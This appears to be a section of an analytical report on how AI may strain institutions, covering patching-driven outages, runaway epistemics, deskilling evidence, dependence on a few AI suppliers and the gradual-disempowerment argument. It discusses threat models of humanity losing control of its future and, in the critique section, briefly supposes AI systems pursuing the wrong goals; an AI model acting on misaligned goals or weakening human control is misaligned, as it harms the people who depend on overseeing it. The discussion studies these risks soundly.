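In one documented case of a shorter chain, AI found security flaws and so created work for everyone who had to fix them. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how AI helped to find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language that powers websites around the world. After an alert in October, organisations hurried to install fixes. They had good reason to hurry, because Google reports that hackers now use language models to work out a flaw from its published fix. But the patching also caused some limited outages and delays.

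On 17 November an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. The NSA said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after the PHP patching. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a common kind of maintenance, but only Clayton's statement supports the link to AI.

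Nobody has found a common cause for the wider run of outages that month. Microsoft's email service failed on 11 November, a network fault at the FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple had failures a few days later. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix and said that AI was not responsible. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports that the outages still set off panic buying.

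The strain from patching could grow quickly. An organisation that installs 200 patches a year, of which 1 per cent cause an outage, has two such outages a year. If AI finds so many flaws that the organisation has to install 600 patches a year, and hurried testing raises the failure rate to 2 per cent, it will have 12 outages a year. That may still be better than leaving the flaws open to attackers.

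### Can epistemics run away in either direction?

Forethought argues that AI could make epistemics much better or much worse than they have ever been, because both good and bad epistemics reinforce themselves. People with good information and sound reasoning are better at recognising which new sources and tools to trust. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of this, and cults that cut members off from sceptical friends as an example of bad information leading people to worse sources. AI adds a feedback loop because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can carry over. It adds another because the behaviour of early systems shapes what users expect and what companies can sell.

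A simple model shows how this could turn a small difference into a large one. The model is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from data. Let x stand for the quality of a society's epistemics, from 0 to 1, and let its distance from a midpoint of 0.5 grow by 10 per cent a year:

xₜ = 0.5 + (x₀ − 0.5) × 1.1ᵗ

A society that starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.63 after ten years, while one that starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.37. After roughly 24 years, the first would reach 1 and the second 0.

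The model leaves out several forces that push back, most of which Forethought acknowledges.

- Effort: people stop maintaining good epistemics when nothing seems wrong, while anyone who spreads lies needs willing helpers and provokes opposition.
- Adaptation: deceivers become subtler as fact-checking improves, and people who have lost trust in their sources look for new ways to check claims.
- Limits: some questions stay uncertain however well people reason, and even badly misled people can compare what they hear with the physical world or with news from abroad.

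The next table adds a correcting force. Each year, after the 10 per cent growth, this force removes a fixed share of the distance from the midpoint.

| Share removed each year | Start at 0.55, after ten years | Start at 0.45, after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 12% | 0.54 | 0.46 |

If correction removes more than about 9 per cent a year, both societies drift back towards the middle. Forethought's argument therefore depends on AI weakening the correcting forces, which it could do by replacing human helpers with cheap automated labour and by changing the flow of information faster than people can adapt. Both are plausible, but nobody has measured the rate of reinforcement or correction. Some corrections still happen quickly. For example, reporters found the invented studies in the US report on children's health in about a week. Forethought also suggests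 that some tools, such as software that traces a claim's source, may help honest people more than dishonest ones.

### Does AI wear institutions down by design?

Forethought thinks AI could help or harm institutions, but Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, expect only harm. *How AI Destroys Institutions* calls AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They argue that AI harms these institutions in three ways, even when people use it as its designers intended.

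- Expertise: AI looks accurate, so staff hand over tasks that need skill and get less practice. Employers under financial pressure then replace people, and nobody passes on what an experienced employee knew to a successor.
- Decision-making: automation removes the moments at which someone could stop, object or take responsibility, so the institution finds it harder to change course.
- Human connection: people who deal with machines have fewer chances to argue in good faith and build a shared purpose with colleagues.

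Hartzog and Silbey consider the argument that better design could keep officials accountable, but they doubt that people eager to save time or money would resist the shortcuts. The US housing department's review of its regulations fits their second criticism, because officials had to write an explanation only if they disagreed with the AI tool's advice to delete a rule. Their claim that AI can only look backwards is weaker, because hurricane models trained on past storms forecast new ones well, though a model may fail when the world changes in ways its data do not cover.

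Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his response, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he argues that their unstated baseline is institutions as they ought to work, whereas real ones often fall short. Paul Horwitz's review of both papers on Jotwell gives one of Perlman's examples, a person who cannot get a lawyer and has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman wants people to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use. Horwitz reads Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution, on the grounds that the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible. He suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that began earlier.

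Perlman is right to compare AI with what institutions actually do, and EPA's field test was useful because it judged the model against the agency's actual practice. But such a comparison can miss a gradual loss of skill, because today's inspectors learned their jobs before they had AI. Hartzog and Silbey's position also seems to leave some room for useful AI. Their Lawfare interview in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) covered the case for tools built for a particular institution. If such tools avoid the damage, the fault lies in how institutions choose and use AI rather than in AI itself.

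### Loss of skills

Hartzog and Silbey's evidence that AI erodes skills is a survey in which office workers described their own thinking. Better evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers counted only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The fall suggests that doctors had become less skilled or less attentive, but the researchers studied only 19 doctors and did not assign patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of it.

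AI can also stop people from learning a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who practised maths without a chatbot, those who used an ordinary one solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

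No comparable study has tested inspectors, toxicologists or emergency planners. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) presents no measurements, but argues that institutions that replace trained staff with AI lose the ability to understand and repair their own systems, and that rivalry between countries makes caution look like weakness.

Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose an inspector finds 60 per cent of violations without ever having used AI, 75 per cent with it, and only 50 per cent when it is unavailable after years of relying on it. The inspector finds more violations overall than if they had never used AI, as long as it is available more than 40 per cent of the time. This calculation could be wrong for emergencies, because a cyberattack or power cut may take away the AI just when the work is hardest.

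### Relying on a few AI companies

AI services fail fairly often. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that days of heavy disruption, based on problems reported by US users, rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The count covers four AI assistants and two cloud services that host such systems. A second supplier may not help, because outages can overlap. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had interruptions within the same few hours on 3 September 2026. If three services were each down for 1 per cent of the year at unrelated times, all three would be down together for only about half a minute a year. The overlap is a reason not to assume that the failures are independent, although one case does not prove a shared cause.

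American agencies already depend on a small number of AI suppliers, such as OpenAI at the EPA and Google at the housing department. Supervisors may not know how much the firms they oversee depend on the same companies, because most financial authorities in the Cambridge survey collected no data on firms' use of AI.

An agency can also lose a supplier because of a dispute. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows it to exclude the company from contracts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's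 designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

People can reasonably disagree about who should set such limits. A company's conditions might protect citizens from abuse by their government, or they might let a private firm restrict what elected leaders decide. Either way, an agency that had built its work around one model would have to rebuild that work because of an unrelated dispute. The security argument could also apply to any supplier that can change a model after selling access to it. An agency can reduce this risk by running an open model on its own computers, but it then needs skilled staff to maintain the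 model. There is no public evidence so far that the dispute has weakened the government's work on any hazard.

### Would institutions that need people less serve them less?

The Pentagon dispute concerns a government's dependence on AI companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about what happens when governments and economies stop depending on people. Their argument has four main steps.

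1. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI could do most of this work more cheaply, and competition would push companies and states to let it.
3. Institutions would then have less reason to look after people, who would also have less power to resist, since strikes matter little to an employer that does not need workers.
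4. Losses in one area would worsen losses in others. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying against limits on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in humanity permanently losing control of its future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. It could affect containment capacity much earlier. A government whose revenue depends on its citizens' work has a financial incentive to keep lead out of their blood, and that incentive would weaken if its revenue came mostly from AI. The history of leaded petrol suggests this incentive was never very strong by itself.

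Their closest real-world parallel is states that live off oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over much longer periods, found no sign that oil generally caused dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

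*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies and machines even if they earned no wages, and that governments could tax AI systems' income. It argues that, unless the AI systems themselves pursued the wrong goals, the likelier danger is that a few owners and officials would hold nearly all the power. It adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Some people usually organise against changes that hurt them, and the expectation of advanced AI could provoke serious conflict before the technology arrives.

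Laws might also protect people after their work stops being valuable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would lose something in a conflict, but only while that loss stays large compared with what AI can produce. If laws still bound AI after people had lost their bargaining power, people's protection would depend on the goals of whoever enforced those laws.

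*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as a badly distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. The paper suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone long before AI competes by itself, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. It offers some early evidence about individuals, but does not show that any institution has started to serve people less.

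### Observed and projected effects

| Effect | Status |
|---|---|
| A failure in one institution spreads to others | Observed, in cases without AI |
| Patching flaws that AI found disrupts other agencies | Observed at the NSA, on one official's account |
| People lose or fail to gain skills | Measured in doctors and students, projected for regulators |
| A dispute threatens a government's access to an AI supplier | Observed, with no measured effect on hazards |
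| Epistemics become far better or far worse | Projected |
| AI destroys civic institutions by design | Projected |
| Institutions serve people less because they need them less | Projected, with a disputed parallel in oil states |

The projected effects are the largest and the hardest to test in advance. Researchers could look for early signs, such as whether governments that come to rely on taxes from AI companies spend less on public health than similar governments that still rely on wage taxes.
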